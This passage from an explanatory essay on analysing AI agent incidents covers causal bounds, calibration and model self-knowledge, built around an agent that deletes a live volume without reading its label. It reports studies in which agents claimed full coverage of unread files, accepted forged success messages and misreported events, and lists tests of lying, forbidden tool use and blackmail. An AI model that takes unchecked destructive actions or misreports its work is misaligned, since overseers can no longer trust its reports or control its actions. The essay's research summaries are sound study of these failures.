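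Chatzi and colleagues save the random-number generator's state at every token, which takes little memory. Saving only the random seed is not enough, because the edited text may have a different number of tokens and the noise would be applied to the wrong ones. If nobody saved the states, an investigator with access to the model's probabilities can use the method of Ravfogel and colleagues, which infers noise that could have produced the observed text. Many sets of noise fit the same text, so the result is a range of possible continuations.

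This accounts only for the agent's actions. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) models an agent and its environment together, using Gumbel-max for the agent's actions and a separate model for the environment's responses. The environment needs its own model because an operator can read the sampler's code but can't look up how a user would have replied to a question the agent never asked.

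Reusing noise token by token can also mislead. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) imagine a game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. They ask what the agent would have done if it had met a lion, when option 2 means facing the animal. The original noise favours the token "2", so the calculation has a cautious agent face the lion. Their method instead carries over the meaning of the choice, in this case caution, and needs only samples from the model. For the deleted volume, it would carry over whether the agent acted on a guess, regardless of the exact text of its command.

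Fresh draws cause a different problem when an investigator wants to know which step mattered. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, built a four-step run in which the first step had no influence on the outcome and the second was decisive. Redrawing the first step and everything after it also redrew the second, so the two appeared to have exactly the same effect. When Mahale kept the original noise for the later steps, the first step's effect was zero. But the second step's effect was also zero in about one run in ten, because its direct influence and its influence through a later step cancelled out. Anyone who divides responsibility among steps by experiment should therefore specify which kind of draw they used and not treat a zero as proof that a step did nothing.

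### Bounds on whether the action was necessary

Even without a full causal model, an investigator can limit the possible answers. The probability of necessity is the probability that the harm would not have happened without the action, given that both in fact happened. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive the tightest possible bounds on it from observed frequencies. Let a be the probability of harm with the action and b the probability without it, and suppose that nothing influences both the choice of action and the harm. Then:

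max(0, a − b) / a ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(a, 1 − b) / a

Suppose an engineer builds 200 rehearsal systems like the one in the incident, some with working backups. In 100 chosen at random, the agent deletes the volume without checking, and 80 lose their data. In the other 100, it checks first, and 50 lose their data. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, the probability that skipping the check was necessary for a given loss is between 0.375 and 0.625.

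The lower bound is 30 of the 80 losses, because checking reduced the losses by 30. The upper bound is 50, because only 50 of the systems with a check kept their data. The upper bound can be right only if checking also causes 20 losses that would not otherwise have happened. That is possible if, for example, the agent trusts a stale "test" label and deletes the backups too. If the engineer can rule out such cases, an assumption called monotonicity, the answer is exactly 30/80, or 0.375.

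In the original example, deleting the volume without checking always destroys the data, so a = 1 and the two bounds are equal. Both are 0.74 before the investigator takes the missing warning into account and 0.50 afterwards. For the line that reduced deletions from 60% to 30%, the bounds are 0.5 and 1, which match the results from the two ways of using the random number.

Tian and Pearl note that courts have often asked whether an exposure more than doubled the risk of harm. If it did, and nothing else distorts the comparison, the probability of necessity is above one half. It can also be above one half when the risk less than doubles. In the rehearsal systems, skipping the check multiplied the risk by 1.6, and the probability of necessity could be as high as 0.625.

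Experimental data alone can understate the chance that an action caused a harm, as Tian and Pearl show with an invented lawsuit over a patient who chose to take a drug and died. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients given the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 without it. The usual calculation from these figures gives only a 12.5% chance that the drug was responsible. Of every 2,000 patients outside the trial, 1,000 chose the drug and 2 of them died, while 1,000 declined it and 28 of them died. At the trial's death rate without the drug, 28 of the 2,000 would have died if nobody had taken it. The patients who declined it already account for all 28, so the 2 who took it and died would have lived without it, and the probability of necessity is 1.

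Agents also choose when to act, so one that checks only suspicious-looking volumes may have more losses when it checks than when it doesn't, even if checking helps. Combining records of ordinary runs with experiments that assign the action at random is therefore more informative than using either alone.

According to *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025), bounds that allow for every compatible causal model are often too wide to exclude anything, and they widen with each step, so they become less useful over a long run. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) explains that partial knowledge of the causes can narrow them. For the deleted volume, knowing that the agent had no permission to delete backups would rule out one way a check could have made matters worse.

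### Harms that would have happened anyway

The probability of necessity measures how likely an action is to pass the "but-for" test. The test is misleading when something else would have caused the same harm. Halpern and Pearl give the example of two fires approaching a house. Fire A burns it down, and fire B would have done so soon afterwards. Fire A fails the test because the house would have burned without it, but most people and many juries would still call it the cause.

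Suppose the volume's "test" label was out of date, and a nightly clean-up job would have deleted every volume with that label an hour after the agent acted. The agent still destroyed the data before the job ran, even though it could truthfully write that the data would have been gone by morning anyway.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) handles such cases by letting an investigator change the suspected cause while holding some other facts fixed as they actually were. The clean-up job did not delete this volume. If the investigator holds that fact fixed and removes the agent's deletion, the data survives, so the deletion was a cause. Cancelling the clean-up job makes no difference whichever facts the investigator holds fixed, so the job was not a cause.

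Sometimes two actions occur together and each is enough to cause the harm. If a second agent had destroyed the volume's only encryption key at the same moment, either action alone would have made the data unreadable. Halpern and Pearl's earlier definitions count each action as a cause. Halpern's 2015 version counts the two together as the cause and each as a part of it, because the data would have stayed readable only if neither action had happened.

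In the opposite case, the harm requires two failures. Suppose an agent deletes data whose only backup failed the night before. The data would have survived if the backup had worked or if the agent had not deleted it, so both failures pass the but-for test. An agent that writes "but for my deletion, the data would be safe" is correct, but it leaves out that fixing the backup would have prevented the loss just as well.

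The but-for test can also mislead people about repairs. In *CausalLoss-Fin*, Sharma (2026) simulated payment systems with late or missing messages and planted known causes of financial loss in 545 cases. In 70 of them, either of two faults was enough to cause the loss, so repairing one fault at a time never identified the cause. Searching for the smallest set of faults whose joint repair removed the loss identified the cause every time. Sharma tested simple fixed programs that could be re-run exactly, so the method may be less reliable with language models.

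*CausalFlow* (2026), a method for analysing failed agent runs, labels a step as responsible if at least one replacement for it makes the run succeed. Because it replaces steps one at a time, it could miss two steps that were each enough to cause the failure.

An investigator can find only the causes that the model includes. In one of Sharma's examples, an agent closes a case because a message confirming a payment never arrived. If the model has no variable for the missing message, the investigator can attribute the error only to the agent. Sharma also tested a method that could change the agent's actions but not the faults in the messages, and it attributed every loss caused by those faults to the agent. Halpern and Pearl accept that causal claims depend on the chosen model. They regard this as an advantage because people can then argue about which model better represents the events, instead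 of arguing vaguely about blame. For the clean-up job, the model needs a variable for whether the job actually deleted the volume. Without it, the model cannot distinguish the agent's role from the job's.

An agent should be equally careful about claiming credit after a near miss. Halpern discusses a bodyguard who puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned. The victim survives, but the antidote alone did not save them. Similarly, if an agent copies a volume and nobody then deletes the original, the copy was a sensible precaution, but it did not save the data.

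How much difference the agent made still depends on whether the harm would have happened anyway. The clean-up job was due to delete the volume an hour later, so the agent's deletion deprived the service of one hour of access to its data. That is a reason to claim less damage from the agent's action, but both the agent and the job still need fixing. Otherwise, the next agent could delete a live volume on a guess, or the job would delete this volume at its next run.

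"But for my action" also does not specify what the agent would have done instead, and the outcome depends on that. Without the clean-up job, replacing the deletion with a check would have given a 0.50 probability of loss. Copying the volume before deleting it would have saved the data but not the service. Leaving the volume alone would have saved both, but might have left the failed installation unfixed.

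## Stating uncertainty about what the agent could not see

The 0.50 probability of loss after a label check averages two very different cases: 0.1 with an accurate label and 0.9 with a stale one. If a is the probability that the label was accurate, then:

probability of loss after a check = 0.1a + 0.9(1 − a) = 0.9 − 0.8a

An account that gives only "0.5" omits the fact on which the answer depends. The same figure would fit an agent that ignores labels and deletes half the volumes it encounters. No record of the label could improve the estimate for that agent, but in this case the storage system's change history would move the estimate to 0.1 or 0.9.

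How well copying the volume first protects the data hardly depends on the label. If one copy in fifty fails, the chance of losing the data is 0.02 whichever way the label read, unless the copy inherits a "test" label and a clean-up job later deletes it. If the report gives the chance of loss as "0.1 to 0.9 for checking, about 0.02 for copying", readers can see that copying protects the data better even before anyone finds out what the label said.

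### Where the uncertainty comes from

The label is a fact the agent did not observe. When the agent describes what might have happened, it is also uncertain about how other people and systems would have responded, what computation inside the model produced the action, and what role chance played. Different evidence reduces each of these uncertainties, so the agent should state them separately.

| Source | In the example | What could reduce it | What could remain |
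|---|---|---|---|
| Unobserved facts | Whether the label was accurate | The storage system's change history | Everything, if nobody kept a history |
| Others' responses | What the user would have said if asked | The user's past replies to similar questions | How this user would have answered at that moment |
| The model's computation | Why the agent took the volume for a leftover | Saved reasoning, resampling, readings of the model's internal activity | A full explanation of one choice |
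| Chance | Whether the agent would have held back on reading "production" | More runs, which pin down the frequency | Which way one particular run would have gone |

*Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation* (2026) separates uncertainty that comes from limited knowledge from uncertainty that would remain even with complete information. This distinction is less clear for agents. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out that an unreliable tool's answer looks like noise to the agent at that step, but the agent can often repeat the query or check another source. An account should therefore distinguish facts that nobody has checked yet from facts that nobody could know. The label is in the first group as long as the change history exists.

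Knowing the model well doesn't help much in predicting the user, because people and outside systems behave differently from the model. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) lists this among the field's open problems. If an investigator has a language model play the user, the simulation might make "ask the user" look safer than it was. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more uniform and cooperative, gave more information at the start, and pushed back less when something went wrong. The choice of simulator matters too, since Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Asking the real user afterward isn't ideal either,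 because they now know what the volume held.

A model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output) may contain information that the agent's words leave out. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, recorded the activations of three small open models on three kinds of coding task. Simple classifiers trained on these recordings were better than the models' output probabilities at predicting whether a run had succeeded, in all nine combinations of model and task. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a similar gap. A classifier reading the model's internal states gave accurate probabilities, while the confidence the same model stated in words was too high. Both methods need access to the model's internals, which an outside investigator of a commercial agent will rarely have. They also predict only whether an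 answer is right, not why the model chose an action.

A single re-run cannot show what would have happened, because an agent's results can vary even when the sampler adds no randomness. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on every task, with the temperature at zero wherever the model allowed it. Agents still solved some tasks on one run and failed them on another. The likely causes are rounding in the arithmetic and changes in server load, so even a saved random state may not reproduce a run exactly.

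### Observed, inferred or guessed

A reader can judge an account more easily if it marks each statement by its support. A statement is observed if a tool result or message in the log reports it. It is inferred if it follows from something observed together with an assumption, which the account should name. Anything else is guessed. The deleted volume might produce these entries:

| Statement | Mark | Basis, and what would settle it |
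|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted the volume without reading its label | Observed | The log of its commands |
| The live service was using the volume | Inferred | The service went down after the deletion; assumes nothing else failed then; the service's configuration would settle it |
| A check would have left a 0.1 to 0.9 chance of loss | Inferred | Resampled runs with each label; the change history would show which end applies |
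| The user would have recognised the volume | Guessed | Nobody asked; the user's earlier messages might mention it |

Agents often fail to separate what they observed from what they inferred. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), an agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return and received a success message that the experimenters had forged. It declared the job finished without checking the order's status, although it had only inferred the return from the message. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated home that dropped a piece of bread, noticed that its hand was empty, and reported that it had probably eaten the bread, which was in plain view on the floor.

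Each statement an agent marks "observed" needs a pointer to the log entry that supports it, so that a program or a person can look it up, because the agent's word is not enough. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models sets of files to review and compared their final reports with the logs. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread, even though the researchers counted a file as read if a single line unique to it had reached the agent. The agent claimed full coverage in 52.8% of those incomplete runs and did not mention the gap in another 27.5%.

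Marking the statements in an account does not show what the account leaves out. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents that met an obstacle they could not remove without outside help. When the agents asked for help, they reliably named the obstacle but often omitted what they had already done and whether they had verified any of it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) warns that false or unsupported claims can spread into later steps or another agent's work. An account should list the relevant things the agent did not check, starting with the label.

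### When to give a probability and when to give a range

A probability needs a basis, such as a count of similar cases. Language models can use such data well. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), models estimated how often an AI agent would succeed at security tasks, given descriptions and success rates of other agents. Their average errors were between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points on three benchmarks, compared with 12.3 to 20.0 points for predicting the other agents' average. An agent with an audit of the company's labels could reasonably estimate the probability that this one was accurate. Without an audit, it should give the two ends of the range and the condition under which each would hold.

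Some ranges would remain with any amount of data. For the 200 rehearsal systems, Tian and Pearl's bounds on the probability of necessity run from 0.375 to 0.625. Building 20,000 systems would make the two ends more certain, but it would not narrow the range if the loss rates stayed the same. Narrowing it would require an added assumption, such as monotonicity.

Combining probabilities requires care when two precautions depend on the same hidden fact. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with two steps that both succeed if one coin lands heads. Each succeeds half the time, so multiplying gives a quarter, but the two succeed together half the time. The deleted volume has the same problem. Suppose the agent both checks the label and asks a user who relies on the label, and the data is lost only if both precautions fail. Each fails with probability 0.5 overall, which suggests a 0.25 chance of loss.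 If each fails in 10% of cases with an accurate label and 90% with a stale one, the correct figure is:

0.5 × (0.1 × 0.1) + 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.41

The second precaution adds little because a stale label tends to defeat both.

### Scoring stated probabilities

Stated probabilities are calibrated if the claims given a probability of 0.7 turn out true 70% of the time, and likewise for every other value. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower is better. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.9 to two claims, one true and one false:

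(0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

Brier score = (0.01 + 0.81) / 2 = 0.41

Saying 0.5 both times would have scored 0.25.

The agent gets the best expected score by stating the probability that the evidence supports. If a claim is true with probability p and the agent states c, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (c − p)², which is smallest, and therefore best, when c equals p. Too much caution therefore worsens the expected score as much as equally large overconfidence.

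Calibration is not enough, because a forecaster who always gives the average rate is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between cases. Suppose there are many incidents like the deleted volume, and the labels are accurate in half of them. An agent that always gives a 0.5 chance of loss after a check is calibrated and scores 0.25. An agent that looks up each label's history and gives 0.1 or 0.9 accordingly is also calibrated, but scores 0.09. Using the history therefore improves the score by 0.16, and the remaining 0.09 comes from chance in the agent's choices.

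Researchers often report two other measures. Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, calculated across groups of claims with similar confidence. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

### How well agents judge their own work

In most measurements, agents are overconfident about work they have finished. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A fresh agent built on the same model then read each finished change and estimated the chance that it was correct. In a separate condition, the reviewer had instructions to look for bugs before estimating.

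| Model | Mean stated chance | Actual success | Brier score | Brier score when hunting for bugs | Brier score from always stating the actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

Every reviewer did worse than one that answered "50%" every time. Hunting for bugs helped, but it lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence by nearly the same amount on correct and incorrect work (0.11 and 0.12), so that reviewer got no better at spotting failures. The other two models lowered their estimates more on incorrect work, though with so few tasks the difference could be due to chance.

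Doing a task does not reliably make a model better at judging whether it succeeded. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after every tool call on a set of coding tasks, and again after submitting an answer. Only four were significantly better at telling successes from failures at the end than after the first step. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. People seem to learn more from having done a task. In experiments reported in Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a typical person might expect 18 correct answers, get 15, and afterwards estimate about 16, while the chatbots did not adjust their estimates.

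Calibration has improved in some newer models, but not in all. Rabanser and colleagues asked models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 to rate their confidence after each task, and the recent models were noticeably better calibrated. The recent models were also better at telling their successes from their failures on customer-service tasks, but not on a broader set of research and file-handling tasks. Some correct work on the customer-service tasks had been marked wrong because of faulty answer keys, which made models look more overconfident than they were. Calibration scores rose when the researchers left those tasks out. Barkan and colleagues asked three families of models to predict their success before single-step coding tasks, and only the Claude family showed less overconfidence in its more capable models.

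The most recent of these measurements, by Yang and colleagues, covers eight models, including versions of GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 100 tasks in simulated homes. After each task, the agent listed the requirements it had met and gave a probability that its list was exactly right. Expected calibration error ranged from 9.2 to 35.4 percentage points, mostly because the agents were overconfident. AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.86, so the agents were usually more confident when they were right. A simple correction formula, fitted to each model's past answers, reduced calibration error for all eight models.

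When an agent states its confidence also matters. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on long web-research and expert-question tasks. Confidence at the last step predicted the result with an average AUROC of 0.85, but halfway through no measure exceeded 0.60, partly because agents often abandoned one line of search for another. An investigator who finds "90% confident" in the middle of a log should therefore give it little weight as a forecast of the result.

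Some models estimate their confidence well on short questions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) gave 15 models 200 questions. Two had better Brier scores than the human tester, but several did worse than a calibrated-random baseline, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. Training can help weaker models. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small agent for stating probabilities that matched its results, which cut its expected calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent mainly learned which tasks it would fail, and was less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. An agent needs this second skill to account for a single incident.

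All of these studies score confidence about work that somebody could check. A claim about an untried action is harder to score, because nobody saw what the action would have done. There is no good reason to expect agents to be better calibrated about such claims than about their finished work.

### False precision and empty hedging

If an agent says a check would have prevented the loss with probability 0.83, but produced that figure without any runs or records, the two decimal places are false precision. A rate based on real runs can also seem more precise than it is. If a resampled agent holds back in 9 of 10 runs, a standard 95% interval for the true rate is about 0.60 to 0.98. With 90 of 100 runs, it narrows to between 0.83 and 0.94. Giving the number of runs alongside the rate lets readers judge how precise the rate is.

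The opposite failure is a vague hedge such as "Several factors contributed, and a different approach might have changed the outcome." This would be true whatever the label read and whatever the user would have said. A probability range from 0 to 1 is equally uninformative. An investigator can test a hedge by asking what finding would make it false. For example, "If the label read 'production', checking it would probably have saved the data" would be false if resampled agents read the label and usually deleted the volume anyway.

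Some people would rather agents gave no probabilities, since readers can trust a number without good reason. The position paper *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) gives the best reason for this worry, which is that a language model learns from its training text how people talk when they feel sure, but not how often such people are right. The overconfidence that Kaddour and Yang measured fits that description. A stated probability can also change when someone questions the model, as happened in the Claude cybersecurity incidents of 2026.

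The usual argument for stating uncertainty as a number is that nobody can score vague words. If an agent writes "probably" in a hundred accounts, readers can't tell whether it is overconfident, because they don't know what rate the word stands for. If it writes "0.8" instead and is right half the time, they can see that it is overconfident and correct for it. Kaddour and colleagues corrected GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates with a formula fitted to its past estimates. This reduced the calibration error to 0.01, but it could not make the model better at telling good work from bad.

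That reply only works if somebody does the scoring, and scoring an untried action means running it. Until then, the agent should mark any number that comes from the model's own sense of confidence as "guessed", however exact it looks. The objection is much weaker against numbers that come from counting. For the deleted volume, resampling can show how often the agent holds back, and an audit can show what share of labels are accurate. If nobody has done either, the agent should write that it never read the label and that the storage system's change history would show what was on it.

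## How well a model can say what it would have done

Suppose nobody has resampled the agent that deleted the volume, and someone asks it what it would have done. It writes, "If the label had read 'production', I would have stopped." This is a prediction about the model's behaviour, and anyone who has read the log could make one too. The agent's prediction deserves extra weight only if the model has access to information about its own tendencies that other readers of the log lack. Researchers call this privileged access.

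It is reasonable to ask the model what it would have done, because it is usually the same network that chose to delete the volume, so whatever produced that choice is still somewhere inside it. Experiments can test whether the model's answers draw on any of this information.

### Evidence for self-knowledge

In 2024 Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and a second to make the same predictions from records of the first one's behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the first model was more accurate, which suggests that it used information the records didn't contain.

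A less exciting explanation is that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and a model is most similar to itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), from Anthropic, concludes that models do predict themselves better than they predict others, because the predicting model and the predicted model have the same learned concepts, but that this doesn't show they observe their own processing.

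Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tried a more direct test in 2025, called concept injection. Researchers take a pattern of activations that they already associate with a concept, add it to the model's activations, and ask whether the model notices. Because they planted the pattern, they know the right answer. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed it about 20% of the time, according to *Latent Introspection* (2026). That paper reports a similar test on open models, which measured up to 1.66 bits of information about which of nine concepts had been injected, out of the 3.17 bits needed for perfect identification. The paper acknowledges that such readings may show only that the pattern still affects the model, not that the model recognises it. Even a clear success would fall far short of what an incident account requires, because noticing a strong artificial pattern is much easier than working out, an hour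 later, why an ordinary command seemed like a good idea.

Models can also describe habits they picked up in training, even when the training data never described those habits. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) notes that a model trained on examples of insecure code can state that its code is insecure. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices according to randomly set preferences, then asked the models about those preferences in a separate conversation. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) explains that this is a good control because common sense could not supply the answers, and untrained models' guesses had almost no correlation with the true preferences (0.10 and −0.01). But the models might have stored a fact about their preferences during training and later retrieved it without observing themselves choosing.

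A stored fact would serve an investigator well if it were accurate, but accuracy can develop late. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), models learned to make the right decisions long before they could faithfully report how they made them, and the ability to report then appeared suddenly. A model may therefore have a habit, such as trusting volume names, that it can't yet describe.

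### Asking a model about its own transcript

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments closest to questioning an agent after an incident. The researchers showed models their own transcripts and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would have changed their behavior. They found the right answers by making the change and sampling new responses. For example, in 26 of 30 responses, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers a short function could return. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this error in only 1 of 30.

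In one test, a user asked whether the writer of a post had behaved badly and gave their own opinion. The models agreed with the user and then had to predict whether they would have answered differently without the opinion. The correct answer was yes in half the cases. Qwen3-8B almost always answered yes and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B almost always answered no, so neither model's predictions helped show when the opinion had changed its answer. As an outside reader of the same transcripts, Claude Opus 4.8 did better, identifying 67% of the cases in which the opinion had changed Qwen3-8B's answer and wrongly flagging 12% of the others.

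Training on real results improved both Qwen models but didn't reveal privileged access. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B were each trained on identical data about each other, with 23,944 examples for each predictor. Each model's behaviour was as predictable to the other model as to itself.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports the opposite result. A model trained to explain its own internal features, and which parts of the model or the input affected its answer, did so better than other models trained to explain it, including more capable ones. One of the paper's tests used the same pair of models as Karvonen and colleagues, who are unsure why the results differ. They suggest that the advantage may be fragile, or may appear on varied behaviour only with more training data. The advantage appeared after special training, which an ordinary agent answering questions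 about an incident may not have had.

Karvonen and colleagues gave the outside reader, Claude Opus 4.8, three tools for interpreting another model's activations, but none of these improved its predictions either. The tools often detected both the feature the researchers had edited and the behaviour that changed, but almost never detected the causal link between them.

### Predictions about oneself and about AI in general

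A model could make fairly accurate predictions about itself just by knowing how AI assistants usually behave. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, designed a large study to separate this general knowledge from self-knowledge. Their nine evaluations measured:

- demographic bias
- factual knowledge
- giving up a correct answer when the user objects
- choosing wrong answers that earn more points
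- lying under pressure
- using forbidden tools under pressure
- breaking an airline's rules while serving its customers
- handing those customers over to a human
- extreme misconduct, such as blackmail

Six of the twelve model entries were small and medium-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each run with and without reasoning.

Each evaluation had several conditions. In the test of how often the model gave up correct answers, for example, each condition was an academic subject, and the researchers measured the rate for each subject. They then compared predicted and measured rates across conditions. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions tracked the differences between conditions perfectly, and 0 that they didn't track them at all. The researchers varied what the predictor saw, who made the prediction, and whom the question was about.

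| Who predicted | About whom | What the predictor saw | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Itself | A description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model | Capable AI agents in general | A description of the situation | +0.16 |
| The model | Itself | Its own measured behaviour in other conditions | +0.19 |
| An outside analyst (Claude Sonnet 4) | The model | The same measured behaviour | +0.28 |
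| The model | Itself | The exact test questions | +0.24 |
| The model | Capable AI agents in general | The exact test questions | +0.28 |
| Other models, averaged | Themselves | The exact test questions | +0.35 |

Direct self-report was nearly useless. Showing the model the exact questions helped, but asking about AI agents in general worked just as well as asking about "you" (+0.28 and +0.24, a difference within the margin of error). The models' answers about themselves also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as their own (+0.25 and +0.27).

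These results would mean little if all the models behaved alike, because a model would have nothing distinctive about itself to predict. The models were nearly alike in factual knowledge, where only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to one model. On the airline's rules, about 97% was specific to one model, yet self-prediction from the exact material reached only +0.11.

The outside analyst's advantage might have come from being better at reading records than the models it studied. To separate reading skill from self-knowledge, Blandfort and Pawar had each of the six smaller models read its own record and those of the other five. On average, the models predicted their own behaviour (+0.24) no better than the others' (+0.25). Their predictions relied on information in the record that any competent reader could use.

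The word "you" changed only how bad the predicted behaviour looked. On the six evaluations where a high rate meant harmful behaviour, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when they were given the exact questions. On factual knowledge, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves higher than the generic agent. In the test of forbidden tools, every model said in every condition that it would never use them.

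Newer and larger models were not detectably better at predicting their own behaviour. On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour was only 0.02 higher for frontier models than for smaller ones. The margin of error ran from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement remains possible. When models could see the exact questions, their self-predictions added a little information beyond the average behaviour of other models (a partial correlation of +0.12). This is a small sign of self-knowledge specific to each model, though some of the effect could come from reading the questions well.

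The study's evidence is weakest for agentic tasks, which matter most for incidents. In the four evaluations where models acted as agents, they saw only the opening state before making a prediction. Forecasting a long interaction from its start is hard for anyone, so low scores there don't prove a lack of self-knowledge. An agent questioned after an incident may have the whole trajectory up to the decision point in its context, which makes its task easier. The other five evaluations are therefore a fairer guide, because the models saw all the relevant material. In those, correlations ranged from +0.20 to +0.43 for self-prediction and from +0.26 to +0.43 for the generic question.

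### Naming the change that would have altered the answer

In the tests described so far, researchers chose the change and the model predicted its effect. After an incident, the agent often chooses the change itself, as in "If the label had said X, I would have done Y." To test such claims, researchers ask a model to answer a question, rewrite the question so that its answer would be different, and then answer the rewritten version. The rewrite is valid if the answer changes as intended.

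In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) tested whether seven open models could rewrite a problem so that their own answer would change to a given target. In one example, a model had to change a problem about a 16-pound box of sweets so that its answer would be 25. It changed one number, which made the correct answer 22, and then answered 26 when given the rewritten problem. On mathematics, most models produced valid rewrites less than 10% of the time. They did better on simpler tasks, such as judging whether a film review was positive.

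The last step has to take place in a fresh context, without the earlier conversation. Otherwise the model can see its first answer and the answer it was aiming for, and both can influence what it writes next. When Dehghanighobadi and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite descriptions of people to change its prediction of their income, 67% of the rewrites worked in a fresh context, but 99% appeared to work when the earlier conversation was still there. On a set of decisions about loans, medical treatment and similar matters, keeping the earlier conversation instead lowered the figure from 90% to 77%. So if the agent that deleted the volume writes that a "production" label would have stopped it, showing it such a label straight afterward in the same conversation would prove little.

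A valid rewrite can still be uninformative. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) used questions with so few variables that the researchers could run the model on every possible input and find the smallest change that would have worked. When seven models predicted incomes from age and education and then rewrote the inputs freely, an average of 97% of the rewrites were valid, but many changed far more than necessary. In a test on house prices, OpenAI's o3 had to alter a house so that it would predict a price above $1.5 million. In 46% of cases it chose the largest house available, with the most floors, bedrooms and bathrooms.

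When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models changed too little, and average validity on the income questions fell to 36%. For one model, 91% of the invalid rewrites stayed invalid across 50 rewordings of the task, so random variation doesn't explain the failures. The models could produce a change that obviously worked, but they couldn't predict where their own answers would switch.

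Accounts of incidents can have the same problem. An agent might write, "If the user had told me this volume held the live customer database, I would not have deleted it." That is probably true of most agents, but like the example of the enormous house, it describes a bigger change than may have been needed. An engineer deciding what to put on labels needs to know whether the word "production" would have been enough, or whether a name like "data-2-prod" would. The answer depends on the point at which the model's choice changes, and Mayne and colleagues found that models' self-explanations are unreliable about that point.

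Larger models may do better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on film reviews and on whether one sentence follows from another. With each doubling in model size, the share of rewrites that changed the model's answer rose by about 12 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear link with general ability, but the two studies asked for different things. Kalyvas and colleagues checked that the rewrites stayed close to the original text, not that they were the smallest that would work. Their tasks also had only two possible answers each, so they were much simpler than an agent's choice among commands.

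When the model was also asked to identify the reasons for its answer before rewriting the text, its edits more closely matched the evidence that people had marked as important, but they changed its answer less often. Asking an agent to list its reasons first may similarly make its account more convincing without making it more accurate.

### Whether explanations help people predict a model

An explanation can be useful even if its author has no special insight, provided it helps a reader predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models with 7,000 pairs of similar questions about health, business and ethics. A second model saw the first model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to the other, with and without the first model's explanation. The measure of success was the share of the possible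 improvement that the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, for example, the gain is 0.05 / 0.20, or 25%. Explanations from each of the 18 models helped, with gains between 11% and 37%.

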